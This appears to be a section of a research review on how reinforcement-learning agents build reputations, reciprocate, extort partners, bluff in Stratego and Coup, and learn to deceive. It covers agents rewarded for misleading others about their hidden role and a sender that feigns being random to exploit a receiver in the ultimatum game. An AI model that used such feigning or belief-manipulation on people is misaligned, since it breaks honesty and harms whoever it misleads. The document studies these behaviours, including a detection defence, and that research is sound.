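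Reputation can also fail if the audience can avoid the interaction and so learn nothing about the other player. Pei mentions several such models. The chain-store game has a mild version of this problem whenever rivals stay out.

Finally, the audience may care about the future as much as the player building the reputation. Pei notes that Cripps and Thomas (1997) and Chan (2000) constructed equilibria with low payoffs for equally patient players, even though the uninformed player could see the entire history. A patient audience may accept losses now to influence later play, so it need not give in to a player that looks committed. Agents trained in self-play usually share a discount factor, so the guarantees for a patient player facing short-lived rivals may not apply to them.

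## Reinforcement learners trained among partners whose motives or strategies vary

Researchers have reported since the 1990s that two selfish learners playing the prisoner's dilemma against each other usually end up defecting in every round. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, contrasts this with training against a partner that follows a fixed rule. A learner paired with Tit-for-Tat discovers that cooperation earns more reward, and if the game has a fixed length, it defects only in the last round.

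*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why a pair of learners does worse. Each learner adjusts as if its partner will keep behaving as it does now, and defection always earns more against a partner that never reacts. Learners also act erratically early in training, so their early experience is a poor guide to how a settled partner would respond.

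Other results qualify the finding. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two copies of a Q-learner can move from always defecting to Pavlov, a cooperative strategy that repeats an action after it goes well and switches after it goes badly. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), two Q-learners may reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection, depending on how fast they learn and how much they value future rewards. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that self-interested learners can learn to cooperate if they value future rewards enough. But in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), isolated pairs of learners that adjust their strategies in small steps towards higher payoffs converge on mutual defection.

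These learners can all cooperate without being uncertain about their partners' motives. A Pavlov player bases its move only on the last round. Cooperation between two learners is therefore not, by itself, evidence of reputation-building.

### Random motives and private information

Baker reasoned that agents learn to react to a partner only if they meet partners that differ. If a learner meets Tit-for-Tat in half its games and a constant defector in the other half, its best policy is to cooperate when its partner cooperates and defect when its partner defects. Two selfish learners both learn to defect and never meet that variety, so Baker varied the agents' motives. Baker's paper cites the 1982 work by Kreps and colleagues on how doubt about a partner can support cooperation, along with Andreoni and Miller's experiment.

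The method, "randomized uncertain social preferences", changes only the rewards and what agents know about them. Before each training game, it randomly splits the agents into groups. An agent's reward is a randomly weighted mix of its own payoff and its groupmates' payoffs, and an agent alone in its group receives only its own payoff. Each agent then gets a noisy reading of all these weights and is told how noisy the reading is. The noise is set separately for each agent and each relationship, so one agent may know almost exactly who shares with whom while its partner can only guess.

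In the two-player game, mutual cooperation paid each player 2 and mutual defection paid 0. If only one player defected, it earned 4 and the other lost 2. Cooperating therefore lowered a player's own payoff by 2 and raised its partner's by 4. An agent gained by cooperating in a single round if its partner's payoff had more than a third of the weight in its own reward. Under Baker's sampling rules, about three quarters of the agents with a groupmate met this condition. Half of the two-player games put the agents in separate groups, so about three in eight agents met it overall. Partners with a real motive to cooperate were far more common than the one-in-a-thousand types of the 1982 models.

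*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out the general correspondence between game theory and reinforcement learning. A player's unknown type corresponds to an unknown parameter of the task, and a game of incomplete information corresponds to a distribution of training tasks. In the standard theory, players know their own payoffs, but Baker's agents may be unsure how much they gain when a partner does well, so they can learn something about their own interests from a partner's behaviour.

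Baker used PPO to train agents that were recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one round to the next. During training, a second network estimated future reward from inputs that included the true weights and every agent's noisy readings. The policies did not receive this extra information. They had no separate component for a partner's beliefs, although their training did use data about the information their partners had.

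For the test, Baker restored the original selfish game, in which each agent received only its own payoff and observed this without noise. Training games had a 10% chance of ending after each round, but test games lasted exactly ten rounds. The agents could see the current round number but not the length of the game.

Agents trained with random motives learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, while agents trained only on selfish rewards defected against theirs. The agents with random motives learned to cooperate faster when Baker allowed more noise in the readings. Baker then paired these agents with a program that always defects and another that always cooperates. They defected more often against the defector, so they had not simply learned to cooperate with everyone. These results are averages over ten training runs.

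Further experiments varied the uncertainty itself:

| What agents knew during training | Result |
|---|---|
| Different noise levels and different readings | Cooperation with copies, defection against defectors |
| Same noise levels, different readings | Cooperation with copies, but often with a constant defector too |
| Same noise levels, same readings | Defection, with no reciprocity |
| Exact readings, with groupmates sharing rewards equally | No reciprocity |

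Baker also had each agent play an older version of its policy 10% of the time, which made reciprocity much more stable.

Private information therefore mattered, and there are two possible explanations. Baker's is that an agent unsure of its relationship with a partner learns to infer it from the partner's behaviour. If a well-informed partner cooperates, the two probably share rewards, so it is worth cooperating in return. When all agents have the same information about the relationship, an agent learns nothing new about it from its partner's actions.

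The other explanation adds a step that Baker did not test. Once unsure agents copy their partners, a well-informed selfish agent can gain by feigning a type, acting as if it shared rewards. If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, constant cooperation with a copying partner earns an average of 20, compared with 4 for constant defection. Giving both agents identical readings would also prevent this pretense, because the partner would know as much as the selfish agent does.

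Agents in the test games may have reason to feign unselfish motives. Each agent knows that its own rewards are selfish but not how much its partner knows, and Milgrom and Roberts's example of the two rivals showed that this kind of uncertainty can make it worthwhile to give up some immediate payoff. However, reciprocity can also be an equilibrium when there is no doubt about motives, as deterrence can in the infinitely repeated chain-store game. Either explanation would predict the cooperation that Baker observed.

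### Judging a partner by how it treated others

Baker's three-player experiments come closer to reputation in the everyday sense. In each round, two randomly chosen agents played the prisoner's dilemma while the third watched. Games lasted 20 rounds on average, and each agent had a random identifying code so the others could recognize it.

In one test, an agent watched a program that either always cooperated or always defected with others, then played against it only in the last round. The agent usually treated the program as the program had treated others. Agents trained on selfish rewards, or with random motives but exact readings of them, never learned to do this.

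In a harder test, an agent had to distinguish between two partners. It played several rounds with another trained agent, watched that agent play a constant defector, and then played both. Ideally it would defect against the defector and cooperate with its earlier partner, even if that partner had just defected in self-defence. The agents did cooperate more with the earlier partner, by up to 60% in some training runs, but Baker describes the behaviour as far from perfect. It appeared only when agents had uncertain readings and often played against older policies. Baker later found that the behaviour emerged much more reliably when training allowed hostile motives, under which an agent gains from another's loss.

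Both tests measure how an agent judges others, not whether it behaves better because a future partner is watching, as reputation-building requires. Baker could have tested this by blocking the third agent's view in some games and checking whether the two players defected more in those games.

The same training helped in less familiar games. In one, five agents earned points by choosing each other as partners and lost points when a choice was not returned. Selfish learners formed no pairs, while agents trained with random motives formed pairs that often lasted the whole game. In a simulated physical world with food for only two of three agents, two often teamed up, and the third suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game. Random motives also raised the group's reward in two standard games about harvesting and maintaining a shared resource, even when every agent had exact readings, so private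 information was not always necessary.

### Partners that adapt during the game

Whereas Baker varied agents' motives, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, kept every learner selfish and varied its partners' strategies. They used a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so each player gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

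A learner played half its training games against another learner and half against a simple program. Five random probabilities set how likely the program was to cooperate in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The learner wasn't told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work that out from the partner's moves.

The learners were again recurrent networks, trained in one of two ways. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is model-free and makes actions more likely if they bring more reward than expected. Predictive policy improvement (PPI), which the team introduced, trains a network to predict the coming actions, observations and rewards. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours the action that leads to more reward. A PPI agent therefore predicts what its partner will do but does not separately estimate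 what its partner believes.

Averaged over ten runs, both kinds of learner came to cooperate with other learners. Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up. Learners that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, as did learners that trained with the full mix but received a description of each partner at the start. The description gave the exact probabilities if the partner was a program, or a flag if it was another learner. Cooperation therefore required both a variety of partners and the need to discover whom they were facing.

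The team's explanation relies on extortion, a way of playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. Suppose cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives its partner 2. An extorter might cooperate 80% of the time after its partner has cooperated and never after its partner has defected. If the partner cooperates in a share p of all rounds, it loses an average of p points a round and receives 2 × 0.8p. Its net gain is 0.6p, so it does best by always cooperating. The extorter receives 2p and loses 0.8p, which leaves it 1.2p, twice as much as its partner.

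Extortion works only on a partner that adjusts to it. Weis and colleagues therefore built up the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random programs. It learned to identify a program during a game and move towards the best reply. The network's weights stayed fixed during play, so the adjustment came entirely from its memory of earlier rounds. Researchers call this in-context learning.
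2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating. The new agent earned about 0.9 a round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C. With these payoffs, an agent can earn more than 1 only by cooperating less than its partner does.
3. They took two extorters and trained them against each other. Each drew more cooperation out of the other during a game, and further training strengthened the tendency until the PPI agents cooperated.

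The third stage depends on both players continuing to adapt. Two players that rigidly followed the 80% rule would cooperate less and less until both defected, since each would return only part of the other's cooperation. But a player that can adjust earns more against such a rule by cooperating more, and here both players could adjust.

The model-free agents were less stable at this stage. The A2C extorters began to cooperate more, but in some of the five runs they later went back to defecting. They cooperated when they trained in the full mix from the start, which suggests that an agent does not need a predictive model of its partner to learn this behaviour.

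The learners also cooperated selectively rather than from a fixed habit. Partway through training in the full mix, both kinds of learner tried to extort at the start of a game and then cooperated more with other learners. Once they recognised a program that did not reward cooperation the way Tit-for-Tat does, they mostly defected.

Weis and colleagues' agents defected when they knew their partners, which resembles what reputation theory predicts when a player's type is revealed. But these agents received descriptions of their partners throughout training. They never needed to work out who their partner was, so they may never have developed the adaptability that makes extortion possible. Testing the reputation account would require taking agents that already cooperate and revealing one agent's identity to its partner just before a game.

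### When the designer supplies the reputation

Other experiments give agents a reputation score that a rule computes from past actions. Unlike a reputation in the game-theoretic sense, this score can exist even when everyone in the population has the same motives, and an agent can respond to it without inferring anything about its partner.

Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether Q-learners would use such scores. Ten agents, each labelled 1 or 0, met in random pairs. An agent earned a 1 by cooperating with a partner labelled 1 or defecting against a partner labelled 0. Under this rule, cooperating only with partners labelled 1 is a stable strategy for the whole group. Models in which agents copy successful neighbours predict about 70% cooperation when a cooperator's partner gains five times what the cooperator loses.

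The Q-learners mostly ignored the labels and defected. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40%. A label is useful only if others act on it, and no agent does at the start of training. The agents also had no way to tell which label meant "good", since cooperating only with partners labelled 0 could have worked just as well.

When two of the ten agents had a fixed strategy of always cooperating with partners labelled 1 and defecting against the rest, the other eight reliably learned to do the same. When agents also had to learn how to assign the labels, giving half the population a fixed strategy raised cooperation among the learners to only 30%. Cooperation among the learners reached 80% when the researchers also rewarded each agent for using a strategy that would do well against itself.

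In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), 400 agents on a grid learned both how to play and how to rate their neighbours. An agent's rating also scaled part of its reward. The researchers compared this with a version in which agents saw the ratings but received only the game's payoffs, and with a version without ratings.

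| Average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Mild temptation to defect | Stronger temptation |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 0% | 0% |
| Ratings visible only | 95% | 0% |
| Ratings visible and built into the reward | 100% | 98% |

Visible ratings were enough for cooperation when the temptation was mild, so the agents could learn from payoffs alone that a rating was worth having. Under stronger temptation, cooperation depended on the change to the reward.

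*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) also rewards agents for their reputations. Fifteen agents played in random groups of five, formed opinions of one another by fixed rules, and in some versions averaged their opinions with those of others. They cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while agents without reputations consistently defected. Cooperating reduced an agent's reward by 1 each round, but its reputation added between −1 and 1 to its reward every round. An agent could therefore gain more from a better reputation than it lost by cooperating, even if the others didn't treat it differently. How far opinions spread made little difference in this game, perhaps because the groups changed so often that agents soon observed most of the others directly.

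Some researchers use the word "reputation" even more loosely. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), an agent's reputation determines how much it learns from its neighbours' experience compared with its own.

### An agent that pays for a good name

In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) train agents, named COOPER, that each keep a reputation score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. One network updates the scores using neighbours' opinions, another updates them after direct encounters, and a policy uses them to choose actions. Training uses the game's rewards, with added terms that encourage exploration and keep an agent's scores close to its neighbours', but includes no reward for having a good reputation.

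One test placed a single COOPER agent among nine programs that defected against anyone whose score was not above 0.5. A program raised a partner's score by 0.25 each time the partner cooperated and lowered it by 0.25 each time the partner defected. Cooperating reduced an agent's own payoff by 0.3 and raised its partner's by 0.5. With a starting score of zero and no gossip, the agent had to cooperate with a program three times, losing 0.9 in total, before the program would cooperate with it. The agent learned to keep its score above the threshold and earned more than agents trained by other methods. Its favourable assessments of the programs also spread by gossip, so the programs began to cooperate with one another.

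Another test mixed three kinds of partner. Seven programs cooperated only under certain conditions, which included a partner's score, and two cooperated with everyone. The COOPER agent cooperated at a high rate with the seven and slightly less often with the two, which would have kept cooperating even if exploited. Song and colleagues suggest that it did not exploit them more because information about it would have reached the other partners.

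This is the clearest case here of an agent that accepts a loss because of how others will respond to its record. It treats partners differently when it gains less from cooperation, so a habit of generosity does not explain its behaviour. But the programs around it react to a number and have no beliefs about its motives. The Q-learner that faced simple rivals in the chain-store game could learn the same kind of investment.

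In a fully connected group made up only of COOPER agents, the agents tended to alternate between cooperating with and defecting against each partner. Cooperation fell when Song and colleagues removed the gossip network, and it never appeared without the network that learns from direct encounters. The scores evidently helped the agents learn to cooperate, but they are not estimates of a partner's type, because training shapes them only to be useful for choosing actions.

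A reputation for cooperating can also attract defectors, unless the agent is known to retaliate. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) let 32 learners choose their partners after seeing each candidate's recent actions. Cooperation took longer to spread when the learners saw five or ten actions instead of one, because defectors could pick out agents that cooperated with everyone and avoid those that retaliated. When agents saw each candidate's identity but only its last action, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions. Defectors then needed to learn only which agent to exploit, whereas a popular cooperator had to learn to resist many different defectors.

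### Reciprocity or a feigned type

Variety among partners appears to cause reactive play. Baker, Weis and colleagues, and Anastassacos and colleagues each compared training with and without some source of variety or private information, and found that adding it could turn defection into reciprocity. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* reports that when agents in a population learn at different speeds, slow learners can remain reciprocal while others turn to defection. Reciprocity can then recover later, though the cooperation does not last.

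These comparisons explain how agents acquire the behaviour, but they do not establish that a trained agent cooperates to influence what its partner thinks of it. Of the five signs of reputation-building, the easiest to confirm is that the behaviour lowers the agent's immediate reward, as cooperation plainly did in the experiments by Baker, Weis and Song. Another sign, gaining from other players' responses, is also clear for the extorters and the COOPER agent.

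The remaining signs are largely untested. Baker's agents could not know when a game would end. Weis and colleagues used a fixed length of 100 rounds but treated it as a stand-in for an endless game, arguing that the difference would barely affect such small networks. Nobody hid a trained agent's record from its future partners to see whether it behaved worse. Baker reports that agents generally did better in tests when told that their exact readings were very uncertain. But this changed what the agent thought it knew, so it doesn't answer the important question of how an agent behaves when its partner's knowledge changes.

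The extorters come closest to feigning commitment. An extorter profits because its partner responds as if the extorter will keep punishing defection whatever happens. When two extorters met, however, each conceded, so neither was committed. The random programs also include some close to Tit-for-Tat, a type that a learner might imitate. If a program counts as close when all four of its reactions are within 0.2 of that rule, about one program in 625 qualifies, or one partner in 1,250 over all training games. In the 1982 models, a probability of about that size can be enough to make imitation worthwhile.

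To test whether learners are passing themselves off as Tit-for-Tat players, an experimenter could train separate groups with no actual Tit-for-Tat programs, a few, and many. If learners reciprocate only to shape an adaptive partner's behavior, removing the programs should make little difference. If they are imitating the programs to gain a reputation, cooperation should weaken when the programs are absent, most of all in the final rounds of a game whose end the learners can foresee.

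## Bluffing by agents with and without a model of the other player's beliefs

A player bluffs when it acts as if its hidden cards or pieces were stronger or weaker than they are. Bluffing resembles feigned commitment because in both the player hopes to gain from an opponent's mistaken inference. Researchers have built some bluffing agents around a model of the opponent's beliefs and others without one.

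### Learning to bluff in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the other's Flag. Players see where the opposing pieces stand but not their ranks. When one piece attacks another, both players reveal their pieces and the lower-ranked piece leaves the board. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the highest-ranked piece, the 10, if it attacks first.

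*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, an agent trained entirely by self-play. DeepNash did not search ahead or estimate how likely each arrangement of the opponent's pieces was. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon website, which put it third in the site's all-time ranking.

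Good bluffing requires randomness. If only strong pieces ever chased an 8, the 8 would always run, and chasing it with weak pieces would become profitable. If weak pieces chased it too often, the 8 would turn and attack. Most of the simple learners that Sahitaj and colleagues tested never settled on an equilibrium of this kind. DeepNash's training method avoids endless cycling by repeating three steps:

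1. It adds a penalty to the game's reward. An agent that chooses action a with probability π(a) loses η × log(π(a)/π₀(a)), where π₀ is a reference policy and η sets the size of the penalty. It gains the corresponding amount for its opponent's action.
2. The agent trains on this altered game, which has a single resting point, until its policy settles.
3. The settled policy becomes the new reference policy.

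Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with a small guessing game. Both players' reference policies chose heads 99.9% of the time. After one pass, one player chose heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%, and further passes moved them towards equilibrium. The idealised version of the method provably converges, but in Stratego the evidence for convergence is how DeepNash plays.

In one match, DeepNash used a Scout (rank 2) to chase an opponent's 8. Only a 9 or a 10 could safely do this, so the opponent seems to have taken the Scout for the 10. The opponent led it towards their Spy and attacked with the Spy. The Scout outranks the Spy, so the opponent lost the one piece that could have captured DeepNash's real 10 by surprise. Perolat and colleagues call this a positive bluff, because the piece appeared stronger than it was.

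In a negative bluff, a strong piece appears weak. In another match, DeepNash moved its hidden 10, and the opponent apparently suspected it was a weaker piece, perhaps the Spy approaching the opponent's own 10. The opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.

The two bluffs support each other, because an opponent would have little reason to attack an advancing piece if DeepNash advanced only with strong ones. A policy of moving strong and weak pieces in the same way could produce both bluffs without any plan to deceive a particular opponent. Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "bluffing" because a human observer naturally would. Their examples show that DeepNash can make such moves, but not how often it does or how much it gains from them on average.

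Other positions show more directly that DeepNash gives something up to keep information hidden. In one, its 9 could have captured a 6, but the policy gave that move no weight, probably because capturing would have revealed the 9. In another, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8 but knew the ranks of many of the opponent's best pieces, while its own remained hidden. Its network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won.

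DeepNash receives some information about what its opponent can know. For each of its own pieces, one of its inputs gives the probability of each rank, based on the rules and on which pieces have moved or been revealed. If no ranks are known yet, a piece that has moved has a 1 in 33 chance of being the 10, because 33 of the 40 pieces can move. The input stays at 1 in 33 if the piece then chases an 8, although a human opponent would sharply raise their own estimate. The input therefore represents what the opponent can deduce from the rules, but not what the opponent will infer from DeepNash's behaviour. DeepNash had to learn from wins and losses how to exploit that inference.

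A later agent, Ataraxos, adds a separate belief network. As *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) explains, Ataraxos first learns a policy by self-play. The belief network then learns from those games to guess what the opponent has, not what the opponent thinks Ataraxos has. These guesses help the agent search for better moves during a match. Any bluffing in the original policy must have come from self-play, because the belief network did not yet exist.

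Self-play without search can now produce superhuman results in some games with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play a real-time strategy game using only rewards for winning and losing. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These scores don't measure bluffing, but they weaken the argument that strong play under hidden information requires a hand-built model of the opponent.

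### Lying about cards in Coup

Bluffs are easier to count in the card game Coup. Each player starts with two hidden cards, and each card permits certain actions. A Duke, for example, lets its owner take three coins. Players may claim a card they don't hold, and anyone may challenge a claim. A player caught lying loses a card, and so does a player who challenges an honest claim. The last player with a card wins.

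Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, trained agents for this game with a form of deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table to estimate values. The network received the agent's own cards, the public state of the game and the history of actions. It had no component for modeling other players' beliefs.

The network estimated four values for each action: future rewards from winning, from successful lies, from successful challenges, and from tricking opponents into challenging honest claims. A win was worth 10 and each of the other successes 1. The researchers could set the weight of each value in the agent's decisions. One agent learned with weight on both winning and lying, so it had a reason to lie even when lying did not help it win. In this respect it resembles Kreps and Wilson's tough incumbent, which enjoys fighting.

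A more informative agent was trained with weight only on winning, and it still told some lies. After training, Keane and colleagues varied the weight on lying from −5 to 5 and ran 5,000 games at each setting. With a weight of 1, lies made up as much as 70% of the agent's actions, and it won less often. With negative weights, the agent almost stopped lying, and its win rate barely changed.

An agent can therefore learn to lie because lying sometimes helps it win, but this agent's lies contributed little to its success. Keane and colleagues suggest that lying helps in only a few situations in this game. Their test also used opponents with fixed policies. Opponents that could learn might have stopped challenging the honest agent, rewarding its reputation for honesty, or they might have exploited its lack of bluffing.

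### Bluffing in one match and reputation across matches

A Stratego player's hidden pieces and a Coup player's hidden cards change with every match, so a successful bluff may have no effect on later opponents. In the chain-store game, the incumbent's type stays the same from one rival to the next.

DeepNash and the Coup network both take input only from the current game, so neither can use the fact that an opponent caught it bluffing in an earlier one. A human who played DeepNash repeatedly might learn how often it bluffs, but DeepNash could not adjust its play in response. To build a reputation across matches, an agent would need either a record of earlier matches or a policy trained to take later matches into account.

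Stratego also offers little incentive to build a reputation against a strong opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, the most a player can earn by publicly committing to a randomised strategy (its Stackelberg value) equals its equilibrium payoff, which it can secure without commitment. Ahmadi and colleagues' results on deception suggest that a player may still profit from misleading a weaker opponent over several matches.

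Researchers could turn these games into tests of reputation by having an agent play a series of opponents and showing each opponent the hands revealed in earlier matches. Some agents could have a lasting private reason to prefer honesty, such as a penalty for lying. An agent without such a reason could then gain by lying less early in the series and more near its end.

### Rewarding an agent for misleading others

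In *Rescue the General*, a computer game made for research on deception, each player keeps the same hidden role for the whole game, and others can infer it from the player's actions. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) uses a version with four blue players, one green and one red. Blue players try to drag a general to safety, red tries to find and kill him, and green harvests trees. Only red can see the roles of nearby players. The players communicate only by moving and shooting.

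The researchers gave each agent a "deception module", which learned to predict what other agents thought that agent's role was. The module learned by comparing its guesses with the other agents' actual predictions. It also predicted what another agent would expect its own agent to do if that agent were red, green or blue.

The module used these predictions to calculate how much an action would reveal about a player's role. Let ρ be the probability that a red player would take the action, divided by the action's average probability across the roles the observer considers possible. By Bayes' rule, seeing the action multiplies the observer's belief that the player is red by ρ. In one group of training runs, red received a bonus proportional to −log ρ, so it gained from actions that made it look less red.

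Suppose a blue player thinks there is a 20% chance that a stranger is red, a 20% chance that it is green and a 60% chance that it is blue. The stranger harvests a tree, which a green player would do half the time and a red or blue player 5% of the time. The average probability of this action, weighted by blue's beliefs, is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.14. For a red player, ρ is 0.05 / 0.14, or about 0.36. Blue's belief that the stranger is red falls from 20% to about 7%, so a red player receives a positive bonus. If nobody could see the action, or if blue already knew red's role, blue's belief would change little or not at all, and red would receive little or no bonus.

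When blue players trained against a red agent with the bonus, they assigned an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles, compared with 0.707 when the red agent had no bonus. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player could score 0.659 just by knowing its own role and the size of each team. They conclude that the deceptive red agent left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. But each group had only four training runs, and the 95% confidence intervals of plus or minus 0.08 and 0.07 overlap. The interval around 0.617 also includes 0.659, so the result is only suggestive.

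The bonus also improved red's score in the game itself, from −8.71 to −7.21, where −10 is a loss and 10 a win. The gain was small and appeared only at the end of training, but it suggests that red could profit from deception it had failed to discover when it learned only from the game's rewards. Aitchison and colleagues found that red did not learn to deceive without the bonus, either because deception was worth little or because an effective form was hard to find.

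Green did become deceptive without any bonus, so reward alone was enough to teach deception to one role in the game but not to another. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red's imitation of green made blue hostile to green players, and that green therefore had to avoid looking green to survive.

These agents use their model of beliefs only during training. Aitchison and colleagues then discard the deception module, and the finished policy chooses actions from the agent's own observations. Inspecting the finished agent would therefore reveal no belief component, even though a model of others' beliefs shaped its behaviour.

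### Acting like a random type in the ultimatum game

An agent can also use a model of beliefs while it plays. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, studied agents that model one another at different depths. The simplest agents react without modelling anyone. Agents one level up treat others as simple agents and infer which kind they face. Agents at the next level use a model of those second-level agents to predict how they will form and revise these beliefs.

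Alon and colleagues had these agents play a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives 1 unit and offers some of it to a receiver in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, the two split the unit as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

The receiver considers three types of sender. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability, whatever the receiver does. The other two types are self-interested. They try to keep as much as they can but will raise a rejected offer until they reach a limit. One keeps at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5. The receiver should reject low offers from a self-interested sender to raise later offers. It should accept any offer from a random sender, because a rejection cannot influence the next offer.

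A sender with the deeper model exploits this difference. It first makes a high offer, which a self-interested sender would rarely do, so the receiver concludes that the sender is probably random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them.

To illustrate this with a rough calculation, suppose the receiver starts out thinking the three types are equally likely. Suppose also that a self-interested sender offers an amount a with probability proportional to e^(−10a), so it usually offers little but sometimes more.

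| First offer | Chance from a random sender | Chance from a self-interested sender | Receiver's belief that the sender is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 63.2% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 9.1% | 8.6% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 0.4% | 91% |

The sender can open with 0.5 and then offer 0.2 in each of the other 11 rounds. Random and self-interested senders are about equally likely to offer 0.2, so these later offers barely change the receiver's belief. If the receiver accepts every offer, the sender keeps 9.3 units in total, 55% more than the 6 or so that the receiver would expect a random sender to keep. In the simulations by Alon and colleagues, the sender kept between 40% and 70% more than expected, depending on its type, and the receiver believed throughout that the sender was most likely random.

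This is almost pure feigned commitment. The sender gives up some of its first-round payoff to look like a type that follows a fixed rule, and it gains because the receiver then stops bargaining. In Kreps and Wilson's chain-store model, rivals know that an ordinary incumbent may fight in order to look tough, and its reputation still deters them. The receiver here, by contrast, cannot consider that a calculating sender might be imitating a random one. The simulation therefore shows that an agent can fool a less sophisticated partner this way, but not that it could fool an equally sophisticated one.

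Alon and colleagues also gave the receiver a defence that does not require a deeper model. The receiver checks whether the pattern of offers and its own total earnings look normal for any of the sender types it knows. If they don't, it rejects every later offer, which hurts both players. A sender that knows about this rule must make more varied and more generous offers to pass as random. The sender that insisted on keeping 0.5 would play only when the checks were loose. With strict checks, though, the receiver sometimes mistakes a random sender for a fraud and loses the income it could have had.

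An agent without beliefs could probably learn the sender's trick too, since this receiver responds to the record of offers by a stable rule. It would need practice, though, and perhaps many games, to discover that a generous start brings higher rewards later. There are about 3 trillion possible sequences of 12 offers, although a learner would not have to try them all. The belief-based sender can plan the whole sequence before its first game if its model of the receiver is correct. Explicit beliefs therefore seem more valuable for speed and for new situations than for making the behaviour possible.

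### Do people learn or teach?

Economists have made a similar comparison for human players by fitting models to experiments in which a borrower deals with a series of lenders. Some borrowers prefer to repay, while ordinary ones earn more in a single round by keeping the money. They may still repay early loans so that later lenders will trust them.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, asked whether adapting to experience is enough to explain such behaviour. In their basic model, experience-weighted attraction (EWA), a strategy's score rises when it earns, or would have earned, a high payoff. Their extended model adds "sophisticated" players, who forecast what others will do. Some of these look several rounds ahead and choose the sequence of actions with the highest total discounted payoff, given how the others will learn from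 it. Camerer, Ho and Chong call this strategic teaching.

The extended model described and predicted behaviour better than the purely adaptive one in repeated trust games and in contests where players guess a fraction of the average guess. In the trust games, it also predicted better than an equilibrium model in which players have beliefs about each other's types and make random errors. The data therefore favour a mixture of adaptive players and players who anticipate how others will adapt.

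*Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) compared the teaching model with the equilibrium model in a larger test, using about 25,000 observations of eight-period games from 28 experimental sessions. The paper first measured how common honest or aggressive players were in one-shot games, rather than choosing convenient numbers. The teaching model fitted "modestly better", and both models predicted far better than chance. Most players appeared to be sophisticated, and they became more so with experience.

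A teacher needs to know how lenders respond to repayment, but not what they think about its honesty. The success of the teaching model is therefore evidence that people look ahead, but only weak evidence that they reason about what others believe about them. A later paper by Chong, Camerer and Ho, *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, also allows some long-run players to be short-sighted, so repeated dealings alone need not turn every player into a teacher.

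The result also does not rule out that artificial agents build reputations by learning from reward. The adaptive players in these models do not plan for how their actions will change later play, but a trained Q-learner takes later rewards into account, so it could behave like a teacher without predicting how anyone learns. The increase in sophistication with experience fits either explanation, since people might have come to understand the lenders better or just noticed that repaying early on earned them more.

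The 2002 test also asked participants directly about their beliefs. Their answers were extremely accurate but correlated only weakly with the beliefs inferred from the fitted model. A model can therefore predict people's actions reasonably well even if it describes their beliefs poorly.

### Looking for beliefs inside a trained network

A neural network without a belief module may still have learned to represent its partner, because doing so helps it earn reward. Researchers look for such representations with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property such as the partner's type from the network's internal activity.

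*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) applied this idea to model-free agents with a memory. Each game paired an agent with a partner whose hidden traits were randomly drawn. Neither the network's design nor its training objective encouraged it to model those traits. The agents still developed partner models, but, as the title indicates, only when these were useful. The paper also describes research that found human-like chess concepts in AlphaZero and map-like memories in blind navigation agents. The lack of a belief module is therefore poor evidence that a network represents nothing about other players.

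A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the network, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe may even compute the answer itself from a history of moves stored in the network. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the probe does better on the trained network than on the raw history or on an untrained network with the same design.

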